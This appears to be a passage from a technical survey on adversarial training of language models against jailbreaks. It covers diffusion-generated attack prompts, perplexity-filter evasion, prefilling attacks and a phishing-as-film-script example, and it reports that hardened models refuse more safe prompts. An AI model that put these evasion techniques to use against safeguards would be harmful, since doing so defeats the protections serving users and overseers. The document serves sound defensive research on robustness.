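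People also misspell words on purpose. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from real texts instead of inventing rules for them. Attacks built from these spellings succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa. Human judges rated the attacks 50% better at preserving meaning than TextBugger, an earlier attack, and 40% better at passing for human writing. Adversarial training on the collected spellings helped a BERT classifier recognise toxic text that people had written in unusual ways. These edits are realistic because people made them, whereas a limit on edit distance can't guarantee realism.

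A one-character edit can still reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "The drug is now safe for children" becomes "The drug is not safe for children." *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested whether adding constraints on meaning helps when training the text component of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Training with only a limit on edit distance made the model more robust to altered text but considerably worse at image tasks. Adding the constraints kept the gain in robustness with little effect on image performance.

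### Gaps in coverage

Training on small edits can leave a model open to other kinds of edit. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that searches for the most damaging character edits. They trained two BERT models to classify film reviews, one using one-character edits from Charmer and the other using word replacements from another attack, then tested each model against both kinds of edit.

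| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Success of one-character attack | Success of word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| One-character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Word replacements | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training on character edits had no effect on the word attack. Training on word edits may have made the classifier slightly more vulnerable to character edits, but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

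Testing a defence under restrictions on a single kind of edit can also hide failures just outside those restrictions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a defence that groups similar spellings together before the classifier reads them. The attack succeeded only 0.96% of the time under five restrictions, such as changing only lowercase English letters, but 98.09% of the time without the lowercase restriction.

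### Searching nearby and missing whole groups of prompts

Hu and colleagues separate two reasons why a policy can fail after adversarial training. The training may not have found the worst input near a prompt, or the training data may not have represented the prompt at all. They express the difference through two quantities:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

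$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In these formulas, y is a harmful response, and L grows as the policy becomes more likely to give it. Δ is the set of allowed perturbations δ, which here change a prompt's embeddings. The empirical robust risk, R_emp, averages the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause over the n prompts in the training set. The population robust risk, R_pop, averages the same loss over q, the real distribution of prompts and the harmful responses they lead to.

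A better search improves the estimate of the maximum near each prompt but can't add prompts that are missing from the data. Suppose that 80% of harmful requests in deployment are in the present tense and 20% in the past tense, but the training set contains only the present tense. If the policy fails on 1% of present-tense requests and 60% of past-tense requests, its overall failure rate is 12.8%. The estimate from the training set would be 1%, however thoroughly the developer searches around each prompt.

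Translated requests fall into the same kind of coverage gap. An attacker can translate a request or change its tense without optimising anything, and either change can defeat policies that refuse elaborate attack strings.

Using a larger edit-distance budget is a poor way to improve coverage. A French version of the sentence about the drug, "Les enfants peuvent prendre ce médicament sans danger", is at a word distance of 8 from the original. A budget large enough to include it also includes every other text of up to eight words, in any language.

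### Sampling prompts with a diffusion model

Developers can cover such prompts by directly generating prompts that tend to lead to a harmful response, without measuring their distance from an original. An ordinary language model is badly suited to this because it predicts the response from the prompt, while this task requires working backwards from the response to the prompt.

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, use a diffusion language model for this. Such a model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several passes. It learns the joint probability of prompts and responses, p(x, y), so it can hold the response fixed and fill in the prompt:

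$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(y)}$$

With the response y fixed, p(y) is constant, so the model tends to produce the prompts that most often accompany y. This procedure is called inpainting, after the technique of filling in missing parts of an image. The model starts without an original prompt, so there is no edit distance to limit.

If each sampled prompt succeeds with probability α, the chance that at least one of N independent samples succeeds is:

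$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

When each sample has a 1% chance of success (α = 1%), an attacker who draws 16 samples succeeds at least once 15% of the time, and one who draws 1,000 almost always succeeds. A policy can therefore look robust in a test with few samples and still fail against an attacker who draws many.

Lüdke and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests. At least one prompt succeeded for 98% of the requests against a Llama-3-8B model trained with latent adversarial training, and for 88% against one trained with MixAT. Token search succeeded for only 20% and 1%, respectively. The models had learned to resist perturbations near their training prompts, but many natural prompts still worked.

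The generated prompts had about the same perplexity as ordinary chat messages, so a filter for improbable text would miss them. Low perplexity is only partial evidence of realism, since a fluent prompt can still be one that no user would write.

The quality of the generator matters too. Lüdke and colleagues compared three diffusion models, one of which was trained on 34 times as much text as another. The more text a model was trained on, the better its prompts worked against the most robust policies. Diffusion models further trained to follow instructions did poorly, apparently because that training had weakened their ability to work backwards from a response.

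### How close the generated prompts must be to real ones

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts approximates the population risk if the generator is accurate enough. Let R_diff be the same average as R_pop, but with prompts from the diffusion model in place of real ones. Then:

$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

The loss must always lie between −M and M. The generator's error, ε, is the total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for each harmful response, averaged over responses. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. If 30% of the real prompts for a response are in the past tense but only 10% of the generated ones are, the distance is at least 0.2.

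If M is 5 and ε is 0.2, the two risks differ by at most 2. If ε is close to 1, the bound is almost uninformative, because it is close to 10, the largest difference possible for losses between −5 and 5. Measuring ε would require the true distribution of prompts, which nobody has.

The theorem also assumes that the harmful responses are drawn from their real distribution and that training uses all of the generator's output, but Hu and colleagues use a fixed set of responses and select the prompts that work best. The loss also has to be clipped for M to exist, because log-probabilities have no lower limit.

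A more basic limitation is that R_pop averages over prompts and takes the worst case only within each prompt's neighbourhood. If one phrasing makes up a thousandth of the real distribution, complete failure on it hardly changes the average, but an attacker who finds that phrasing can use it every time.

### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called distributional adversarial training (DAT). For Llama3-8B, it works as follows.

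1. A diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, writes 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful responses.
2. A judge scores the policy's replies to these prompts, and DAT keeps the 16 most effective prompts for each response, 1,600 in total.
3. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings of these prompts in 20 steps to make the harmful response more likely.
4. The update makes a refusal more likely and the harmful response less likely, while a KL penalty keeps the policy's behaviour on ordinary chat messages close to the original.

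DAT sets no practical limit on the size of the embedding perturbations. Only the number of steps restricts them.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B on 100 new harmful requests, so one percentage point is one request. The random edits scramble words and change letters, with 1,000 attempts per request. The "any attack" column also includes repeated sampling of the unaltered request. The last column comes from XSTest, the set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

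| Training | Token search | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

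On a second open model, Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded for 18% of requests after DAT, compared with 93% after continuous training and 75% after MixAT. But after DAT the model also refused more safe prompts, answering 46.4% of them, down from 74.8% before training.

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts, which are also the kind of prompt it trained on. The Llama3-8B results imply that, without those prompts, at least one of the other attacks succeeds for 8% to 18% of requests after DAT, 13% to 17% after continuous training, and 4% to 10% after MixAT. The diffusion prompts are still a serious test because they exposed a real weakness and the requests were new, but they can't show how well DAT handles natural prompts from a different generator.

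DAT did worse in a later test. In October 2026, Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked the released DAT models, and at least one attack succeeded for 47% of requests on Llama3-8B and 44% on Qwen2.5-14B. Diffusion prompts succeeded for only 15% and 11%. Repeated rewriting succeeded for 38% and 35%, compared with the 8% and 0% that Hu and colleagues had measured. Results for this attack depend heavily on how testers implement it and how many attempts they allow. With the stronger version, most of DAT's failures came from prompts written in response to the model's own answers. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own method, self-distillation, had lower rates of 8% and 14%.

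### Why DAT needs both kinds of perturbation

Without the embedding perturbations (the row for diffusion prompts alone), the policy handled diffusion prompts slightly better than the full DAT model did, but random edits still succeeded for 88% of requests. Training on fluent prompts did little to protect it against scrambled words and altered letters.

Continuous training had the opposite weakness, stopping all the random edits but letting through 88% of the diffusion prompts. The perturbations near each prompt and the variety of prompts therefore covered different failures.

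Using more different prompts for each harmful behaviour also helped. When Hu and colleagues increased the number from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion prompts, their strongest attack, fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of safe prompts that the policy answered stayed at around 40%. The attack success rate for the main DAT model in the table was 32% with the same number of prompts, so the exact figure depends on each run's settings.

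They then ranked the 1,000 generated prompts by how likely each was to make the policy give the harmful response, and compared training on the 16 best with training on the 16 worst. At equal compliance with safe requests, training on the best prompts gave 78% robustness to diffusion prompts, compared with 39% for the worst. Training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%, still higher than training on the 16 worst.

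Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the part of natural language that tends to produce harmful responses. The comparison doesn't separate realism from effectiveness, though. The worst prompts failed even against a policy with no defence, so training on them had few errors to correct. A cleaner experiment would compare natural and unnatural prompts that are equally effective.

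### What happens as the budget grows

Each additional edit gives the generator another chance to spoil a prompt. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimates the share of attacks in which every word replacement is valid:

$$P(\text{valid})=\sum_i P(i)\,v^i$$

P(i) is the share of attacks with i replacements, and v is the share of individual replacements that human judges accept. If v is 90%, a text is valid 90% of the time with one replacement, 73% with three, and 35% with ten. The formula treats replacements as independent, although each one can affect the next. The paper argues that the resulting estimates are, if anything, too optimistic.

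Large edits also dominate the perturbation set, because the number of variants grows steeply with distance. Under a budget of three words, almost every allowed text is three word edits away from the original. A trained generator doesn't sample evenly from this set, but an unrestricted search for high loss covers far more bad edits than good ones.

Dyrmishi and colleagues altered up to 40% of the words in short reviews. As the share rose, people found the text less clear and more suspicious, and thought it preserved less of the original meaning. But the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether they gave a review its original label.

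These results are compatible because the studies define validity differently. The 2021 formula counts a text as invalid if even one replacement is bad. A film review can still be clearly positive after several bad replacements, although a single word may be enough to make it negative. Bad replacements probably matter more in chatbot instructions than in film reviews, since changing a number, name or condition in an instruction often changes the correct response.

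*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) measured how quickly failures appear by adding typos to between 1 and 16 tokens of questions that each model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell in both small and large models, but less in the larger ones.

Against BERT on film reviews, Charmer succeeded 64.0% of the time with one character edit and 100% of the time with up to ten. Successful attacks in the ten-edit test used 1.47 edits on average. A one-character budget would therefore miss about a third of these failures, while a budget of two or three characters should find most of them.

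All of these experiments vary the number of edits at test time. To measure the trade-off for training, researchers would need to train the same policy under several budgets and test each version on typos, rewordings and translations. They would also need people to check the targets, because a larger budget could appear to help while teaching the policy wrong answers.

### The case for a small budget

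With a small budget, the search can come close to finding the true worst case. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their certification method on news articles, they measured 62.2% accuracy under Charmer with one character edit. Checking every possible edit gave 62.1%, so Charmer had missed almost none of the articles that one edit could cause the model to misclassify. With two edits, the exhaustive check ran out of time.

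Robustness can also be guaranteed for a budget of one or two edits, although certified accuracy falls steeply from one edit to two. No comparable guarantee covers all translations of a request or all ways of putting it into the past tense.

Small budgets also make the training targets easier to trust. A typing error rarely changes the right response to a prompt, and a developer can screen out exceptions such as "now" becoming "not". A rewritten question, however, needs a new judgement about its correct answer.

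A developer can therefore use separate perturbation sets for separate threats. A budget of one or two characters, with a check that the meaning hasn't changed, suits typing errors. Rewordings and translations need a generator that can change more of the text and a judge to determine the request in each new prompt.

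## Budgets on distributions, likelihood and meaning

An edit-distance budget limits the number of changes to the letters or words of a prompt. Developers can instead limit how improbable the edited text is, how much its meaning changes, or how much the generator's prompts as a whole differ from real data. The table shows how three limits on single prompts apply to edits of "The drug is safe for children".

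| Edited text | Budget of two word edits | Likelihood limit | Meaning limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The durg is safe for chidlren | Allows | May reject | Allows |
| The drug is not safe for children | Allows | Allows | Rejects |
| Children can take this drug safely | Rejects | Allows | Allows |
| What time does the museum open? | Rejects | Allows | Rejects |

The last column assumes a perfect judge of meaning, which no developer has. A limit on the generator's distribution has no column because it restricts how often the generator may produce each kind of text, rather than accepting or rejecting single texts.

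### Limiting how far the distribution moves

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model on the worst distribution of examples within a set distance of the real one. If KL divergence measures the distance, the objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\log\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}$$

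Here p is the distribution of the training data, q is the distribution that the adversary chooses, and κ is the budget.

An adversary that puts all its weight on a share α of the data uses log(1/α) of the budget, however those examples are worded. In the earlier example, the policy fails on 60% of past-tense requests, which make up 20% of all harmful requests. A budget of log 5, about 1.6, is enough for the adversary to choose only past-tense requests, which raises the failure rate from 12.8% to 60%. But if p contains no past-tense requests, any q that includes them has infinite KL divergence from p. A KL budget therefore allows large differences in wording, as long as the data already contain them.

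The hard budget can give way to a penalty, so that the adversary maximises the average loss minus τ KL(q‖p). The best choice of q is then:

$$q^*(x,y)\;\propto\; p(x,y)\,e^{L(\theta,x,y)/\tau}$$

If two equally common examples have losses of 0.1 and 1.1, the harder one gets 1/(1 + e⁻¹) of the weight, or about 73%, at a temperature τ of 1. At τ = 0.25, it gets 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%. The KL divergence from equal weights is 0.11 at τ = 1 and 0.60 at τ = 0.25, so lowering the temperature has the same effect as raising the budget. As τ approaches zero, the hardest example gets all the weight, and when τ is very large, the objective is close to the ordinary average.

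### A generator that reweights real examples

This formula gives every example its own weight, so the adversary may concentrate on examples that no model could learn. In parametric distributionally robust optimisation, a language model defines q instead. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train a text classifier with parameters θ against a generator with parameters ψ:

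$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\psi:\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)\le\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_\psi}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The generator assigns a probability to each text together with its label. Training the classifier on the generator's own samples would be risky, because a poor generator might write nonsense or attach the wrong label. Michel and colleagues avoid this with importance weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}\,L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

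The denominator is the probability that the generator assigned to the example after ordinary training on the same data, before the game began. If the generator's probability for the example has since tripled, the example counts three times as much in the classifier's update. All weights start at 1, so the game begins as ordinary training. Every training example remains a real text with its original label, but the generator can't contribute any new wording.

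Updating the generator is harder. There is no practical way to move a neural language model back inside a KL budget after each step, so Michel and colleagues use the penalty with temperature τ. With some approximation, maximising the penalised objective amounts to minimising KL(q_ψ‖q*). This would still require averaging over the generator's own samples, which gives noisy gradients, so they reverse the divergence and minimise KL(q*‖q_ψ). The generator's loss becomes:

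$$L_{\text{gen}}(\psi)=-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[e^{L(\theta,x,y)/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\Big]$$

The number Z, estimated with a running average over recent batches, makes the weights average 1. The result is ordinary next-word training on real examples, with extra weight on those the classifier gets wrong.

Reversing the KL divergence can change the solution. KL(q_ψ‖q*) mainly penalises the generator for producing texts that are rare under q*, so the generator could end up producing only one group of hard examples, whereas KL(q*‖q_ψ) penalises it for missing any group. The two divergences have the same minimum only if the generator can match q* exactly. Michel and colleagues call the reversal a rather crude approximation.

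The temperature penalty with the reversed divergence nevertheless helped in a small test with two kinds of data in a ratio of 1 to 50. Accuracy on the worse of the two was 49.8% after ordinary training and 49.9% in the game without a KL limit, where training diverged. It rose to 58.4% with an explicit KL limit and 64.3% with the penalty. The standard deviation between runs was 9.3 points with the explicit limit and 1.3 with the penalty.

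Choosing when to stop training also requires a new rule, because the average validation loss favours a classifier that neglects rare groups. Michel and colleagues save the generator at regular intervals. They then calculate each saved classifier's validation loss under the weights from every saved generator, and keep the classifier whose highest loss is lowest. They ignore generators whose estimated KL divergence exceeds log 10, a limit that lets a generator put all its weight on any 10% of the validation data. A version that needs less storage keeps only the best classifier so far.

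On the sentiment task described below, stopping by average error gave a classifier with 0.0% validation accuracy on its worst group. The version of the new rule that needs less compute gave 32.2%, and selection using the true groups gave 51.0%.

### Results on sentiment and toxicity

For the sentiment task, Michel and colleagues added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative film reviews and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier can reach 95% accuracy on this data by checking only for that word. The four groups are the combinations of positive or negative sentiment with the presence or absence of "so".

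The toxicity task uses two collections of tweets and groups the tweets by label and by an automatic estimate of the writer's dialect. In such data, features of minority dialects correlate with toxic labels, and classifiers tend to amplify the correlation. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Training | Sentiment | Toxicity, 25,000 tweets | Toxicity, 100,000 tweets |
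|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% (95.1%) | 53.2% (69.4%) | 19.6% (81.6%) |
| KL limit, separate weight for each example | 28.1% (92.5%) | 54.1% (70.5%) | 17.5% (81.2%) |
| KL limit, weights from a generator | 35.0% (84.2%) | 69.1% (69.7%) | 30.3% (79.9%) |
| Learned weights without a generator | 50.7% (86.6%) | – | 53.5% (76.6%) |
| True groups known during training | 67.7% (77.9%) | 74.5% (65.8%) | 55.2% (72.4%) |

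The generator's weights improved worst-group accuracy on all three datasets without group labels. But the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 9.4 points on sentiment and 10.1 on the larger set of tweets. When Michel and colleagues used dialect labels to choose among the trained classifiers, worst-group accuracy on the larger set rose from 30.3% to 47.6% for their method and from 19.6% to 34.1% for ordinary training. Much of the difficulty was therefore in identifying a robust classifier among those already trained.

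The fourth row comes from *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, a follow-up by Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022). They replaced the generator with a network that gives each example a score f and weights it by e^f divided by the sum of e^f over the batch. The division stops the network from raising the loss by increasing every weight.

The best results without group labels therefore came from an adversary that can't write text. In the 2021 experiments, a much weaker generator, with a perplexity of 227 instead of 50, still reached 43.7% on the worst sentiment group. Writing ability evidently matters little when the generator only sets weights. For a language-model policy, this approach could identify which existing prompts deserve more attention, but a developer would need another method to find new rewordings.

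### Comparing samples with Sinkhorn divergence

Importance weights require a generator that can compute the probability of a text, but some generators can only produce samples. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, July 2026) removes this requirement. The method starts with a pretrained model and trains an adversarial generator whose samples must stay close to the pretrained model's.

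Their distance comes from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one set of samples onto another:

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,c(a_i,b_j)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes Q)\Big\}$$

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q)$$

The plan π specifies how much of each sample aᵢ moves to each sample bⱼ, and c weights each move, here by the squared distance. The ε term smooths the plan so that small changes in the samples give usable gradients. S is the Sinkhorn divergence, and the subtraction makes it zero when P and Q are the same. The adversary maximises the average loss subject to S ≤ ρ.

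If every original sample is 0 and every adversarial sample is 0.1, the KL divergence is infinite but the Sinkhorn divergence is only 0.01. A limit on the Sinkhorn divergence therefore allows samples that never occurred in the data, provided they are close to ones that did. The adversary must also belong to a chosen family of generators, so its samples are realistic if that family produces only realistic samples.

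Zhang and colleagues tested the method on inventory orders and robot navigation, not on language. In a simulated ordering task, it reduced the excess cost in rare situations, relative to orders based on the true demand, from 22.6 to 9.0. In 200 navigation tasks, a robot that planned around the pretrained model's forecasts of pedestrians collided 22 times. With the adversarial generator, it collided 11 times but reached its goal in 195 tasks instead of 200. When the adversary could move the forecast paths freely, without a generator, the robot collided 34 times and reached its goal in only 142 tasks. This supports using a generator to keep the adversary's examples realistic.

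Applying the method to text would raise two problems. Its training procedure normally needs an adversary with differentiable outputs, and sampled words are not differentiable. It also needs a measure of how much one text differs from another. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, notes that there is no clear way to measure the similarity in meaning of two sentences, let alone of two distributions. Work on preference training for language models, such as *TPO* (2026), avoids the first problem by perturbing prompts in embedding space, but the result is no longer text that someone could type.

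### Limits on likelihood

A likelihood limit is based on the probability a separate reference model assigns to the edited text. AdvPrompter's penalty on improbable suffixes is one example. Such a limit allows any fluent rewording, however many words it changes, and excludes random strings.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, build the likelihood into the reward of a generator that writes whole prompts:

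$$R(x')=\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}\big[\log c(x',y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_0(x')^{1/\gamma}$$

Here c is a classifier's probability that the policy's response y is toxic, and p₀ is the reference model. The constants β and γ control how strongly each factor counts. The generator learns to produce prompts with probability proportional to R, so a prompt with half the reward of another should appear half as often instead of disappearing.

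The likelihood factor can penalise valid prompts. Lee and colleagues show three grammatical prompts with almost perfect toxicity scores. Two have log-likelihood scores of about −83 and −88, while the third has −26. Longer texts score lower because their probability is a product over more tokens, but length explains only part of the gap, since the first two prompts have 17 and 16 words and the third has 10.

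Weakening the likelihood factor may let the generator exploit errors in the toxicity classifier, but if the factor is too strong, the generator writes natural prompts that cause no failures. To make the exact balance matter less, Lee and colleagues collect the prompts that exceed a minimum on both scores and retrain the original generator to imitate all of them equally.

A hard limit on likelihood is possible too. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, count how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. They then calculate the perplexity of every window of eight tokens:

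$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

A prompt passes the test if every window scores below 38,276, a threshold that accepts 99.9% of ordinary text. The test reduced the success of two attacks that search over tokens to almost zero, until Boreiko and colleagues changed the attacks to discard any substitution that failed it. Averaged over ten models, the gradient-guided attack then succeeded for 24% of harmful requests, compared with 28% without the test, and random search succeeded for 82%, compared with 89%. A sequence of tokens can pass without making sense because the score depends only on neighbouring pairs of tokens.

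A stricter threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary text held random search to a success rate of about 25% on one model, Llama2-7b, but it also rejected more normal prompts. Even the looser threshold rejects many valid prompts in other languages. It rejected 0.3% of a set of English requests, 37.7% of their French translations and 68.7% of the Finnish ones. To cover translations, a developer would need reference data in each language.

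### Limits on meaning

A similarity threshold compares each edited prompt with its original, so unlike likelihood, it can distinguish a rewording from a fluent question about something else. It also allows translations, which have a large edit distance and may have a low likelihood.

The choice of score determines which changes pass. With the automatic score that Chen and colleagues used, a threshold of 0.9 would accept most word replacements but reject most of PAIR's free rewrites, including any that still make the same request. Such scores can also be too high when meanings differ, because a sentence and its negation share a topic and nearly all their words.

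*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to judge the intent of a prompt. In its training method, AdvGame, a generator writes two versions of each original request, and the judge decides whether each version keeps the original intent. A version that changes the intent always loses to one that keeps it, even if the policy responds very badly to the changed version. AdvGame also gives the policy no preference between its responses to a version that changes the intent, because the right response is no longer known.

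The generator can still satisfy this limit with an invalid prompt if the judge misclassifies it. For instance, the judge might treat a vague prompt as the original harmful request, while the policy reasonably answers a harmless interpretation. AdvGame also penalises KL divergence from the generator's starting model, which keeps the prompts close to readable text but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

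### Limits for each prompt and limits on average

AdvGame's judge checks every prompt, while its KL penalty is an average over many prompts. An average allows the generator to make small changes in most places and large ones in a few. The Wasserstein distance, another measure from optimal transport, shows how much this matters:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

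Suppose d counts word edits, the budget is 2, and the generator changes only one prompt in ten. With p = 1, it can make 20 edits to each of those prompts. With p = 2, it can make six, enough for the rewording "Children can take this drug safely". As p approaches infinity, the distance becomes the largest single change, which gives the usual limit of two edits per prompt.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that an adversary that perturbs the distribution is more powerful than one that perturbs each data point separately with the same nominal budget. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers against a distributional attack with p = 2. The attack leaves misclassified images unchanged and uses its budget on the others. Classifiers that were already robust to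 ordinary attacks became more robust to this one after the extra training, and they kept their original robustness. The gains were smaller for classifiers pretrained on tens of millions of synthetic images.

An average KL limit can hide even more extreme prompts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a model that behaves like its reference model except that, with a small probability α, it produces one particular text. If the reference model gives that text a much smaller probability q, the divergence is approximately:

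$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

If α is 1% and q is e⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 0.95, well below the threshold of log 10 that Michel and colleagues used. A generator could therefore stay within that budget while filling 1% of prompts with a string the reference model would almost never generate.

Whether training would reward a generator for occasional nonsense depends on how much the nonsense raises the average reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning extremely large errors are not very rare, a model can reach any average reward with a KL divergence close to zero and without becoming more useful. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, and the theorem doesn't apply to bounded rewards. If a generator's reward is a probability of failure, nonsense in 1% of its prompts can add at most 0.01 to the average, but this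 limit doesn't hold for a reward based on the negative log-probability of a refusal, which is unbounded.

Average limits suit a developer who expects the mix of ordinary prompts to change, for example because more users write in another dialect. A developer who trains against attackers has to check each prompt, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works and every training prompt needs a correct target. This is true even if a KL penalty already keeps the generator's output close to natural text.

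## How the policy is updated on edited prompts

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and the policy refuses. The generator then rewrites the request as part of a film script, and the policy writes the email. A developer can train the policy on this failure in several ways, which differ mainly in what parts of a response they evaluate.

A policy chooses each token based on the prompt and the response tokens it has already written, called the prefix. It therefore has a separate next-token probability distribution for every prefix, and any one loss evaluates only some of these distributions. In the formulas below, x is the original request, x′ the edited prompt, y⁺ a safe response and y⁻ a harmful one.

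### Supervised training on a refusal

The simplest update makes one chosen refusal more likely:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^+_t \mid x', y^+_{<t}\big)$$

Here y⁺ₜ is the t-th token of the refusal, and y⁺_{<t} is the prefix before it. The refusal can be a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, I can't do that", which Xhonneux and colleagues used for every harmful request.

The training target can also be the policy's own answer to the original request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collected prompts that a model refused in their original form but answered when edited, then trained the model to respond to both versions as it had to the original. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. This target stays up to date with the model's abilities and the developer's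 rules. But if the model answers the original request badly, training teaches it to answer the edited versions badly too, so Irpan and colleagues removed such cases.

The loss evaluates the policy after "Sorry" and "Sorry, I", but not after "Sure" or the first line of a phishing email. Suppose the policy opens with "Sure" 90% of the time, and 95% of those openings lead to a harmful answer. If training cuts the chance of opening with "Sure" to 0.1%, the chance of a harmful answer beginning with "Sure" falls from 85.5% to about 0.1%, even if 95% of the remaining "Sure" openings still lead to one.

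Older models behaved similarly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore greatly reduce harmful answers by changing only the opening words. The safety-trained chat version almost never complied when asked directly, but it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of one, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. Supplying an opening like this is called prefilling, and anyone who runs an open model can do it.

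### Lowering the harmful response as well

Many adversarial training methods, including R2D2, continuous training and distributional adversarial training (DAT), add a term that makes a harmful response less likely:

$$L(\theta)=-\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x')+\log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x')$$

Xhonneux and colleagues call these the toward loss and the away loss. The away loss has no minimum, because the policy can always make y⁻ less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to keep training from pushing either loss too far, but Hu and colleagues found that removing the cut-offs improved robustness.

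The away loss lowers the probability of one harmful text but doesn't specify where that probability should go. Moving it to a differently worded phishing email reduces the loss as much as moving it to a refusal. The toward loss helps by raising the probability of a refusal, but only the specific one used as its target.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured the effect on the released DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B by calculating the probability of fixed texts as answers to plain harmful requests. Relative to the original model, the average log-probability per token rose by 4.0 for DAT's usual one-sentence refusal, but fell by 105.8 for harmful answers and by 45.5 for ordinary refusals worded differently. In 100,000 responses to harmful requests, the DAT model gave the same answer 99.7% of the time.

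### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the gap between the two responses. Xhonneux and colleagues adapted this kind of loss to adversarial prompts, using the margin:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

The reference π₀ is the policy before training. It receives the original request because training became unstable when it received the attacked one. DPO minimises −log σ(βh), where h is the margin, β is a constant, and σ maps βh to a number between 0 and 1. Xhonneux and colleagues instead minimised (h − 1/(2β))², which stops increasing the margin once h reaches 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, this happens at h = 5, where the odds of the safe response against the harmful one are about 148 times those under the reference.

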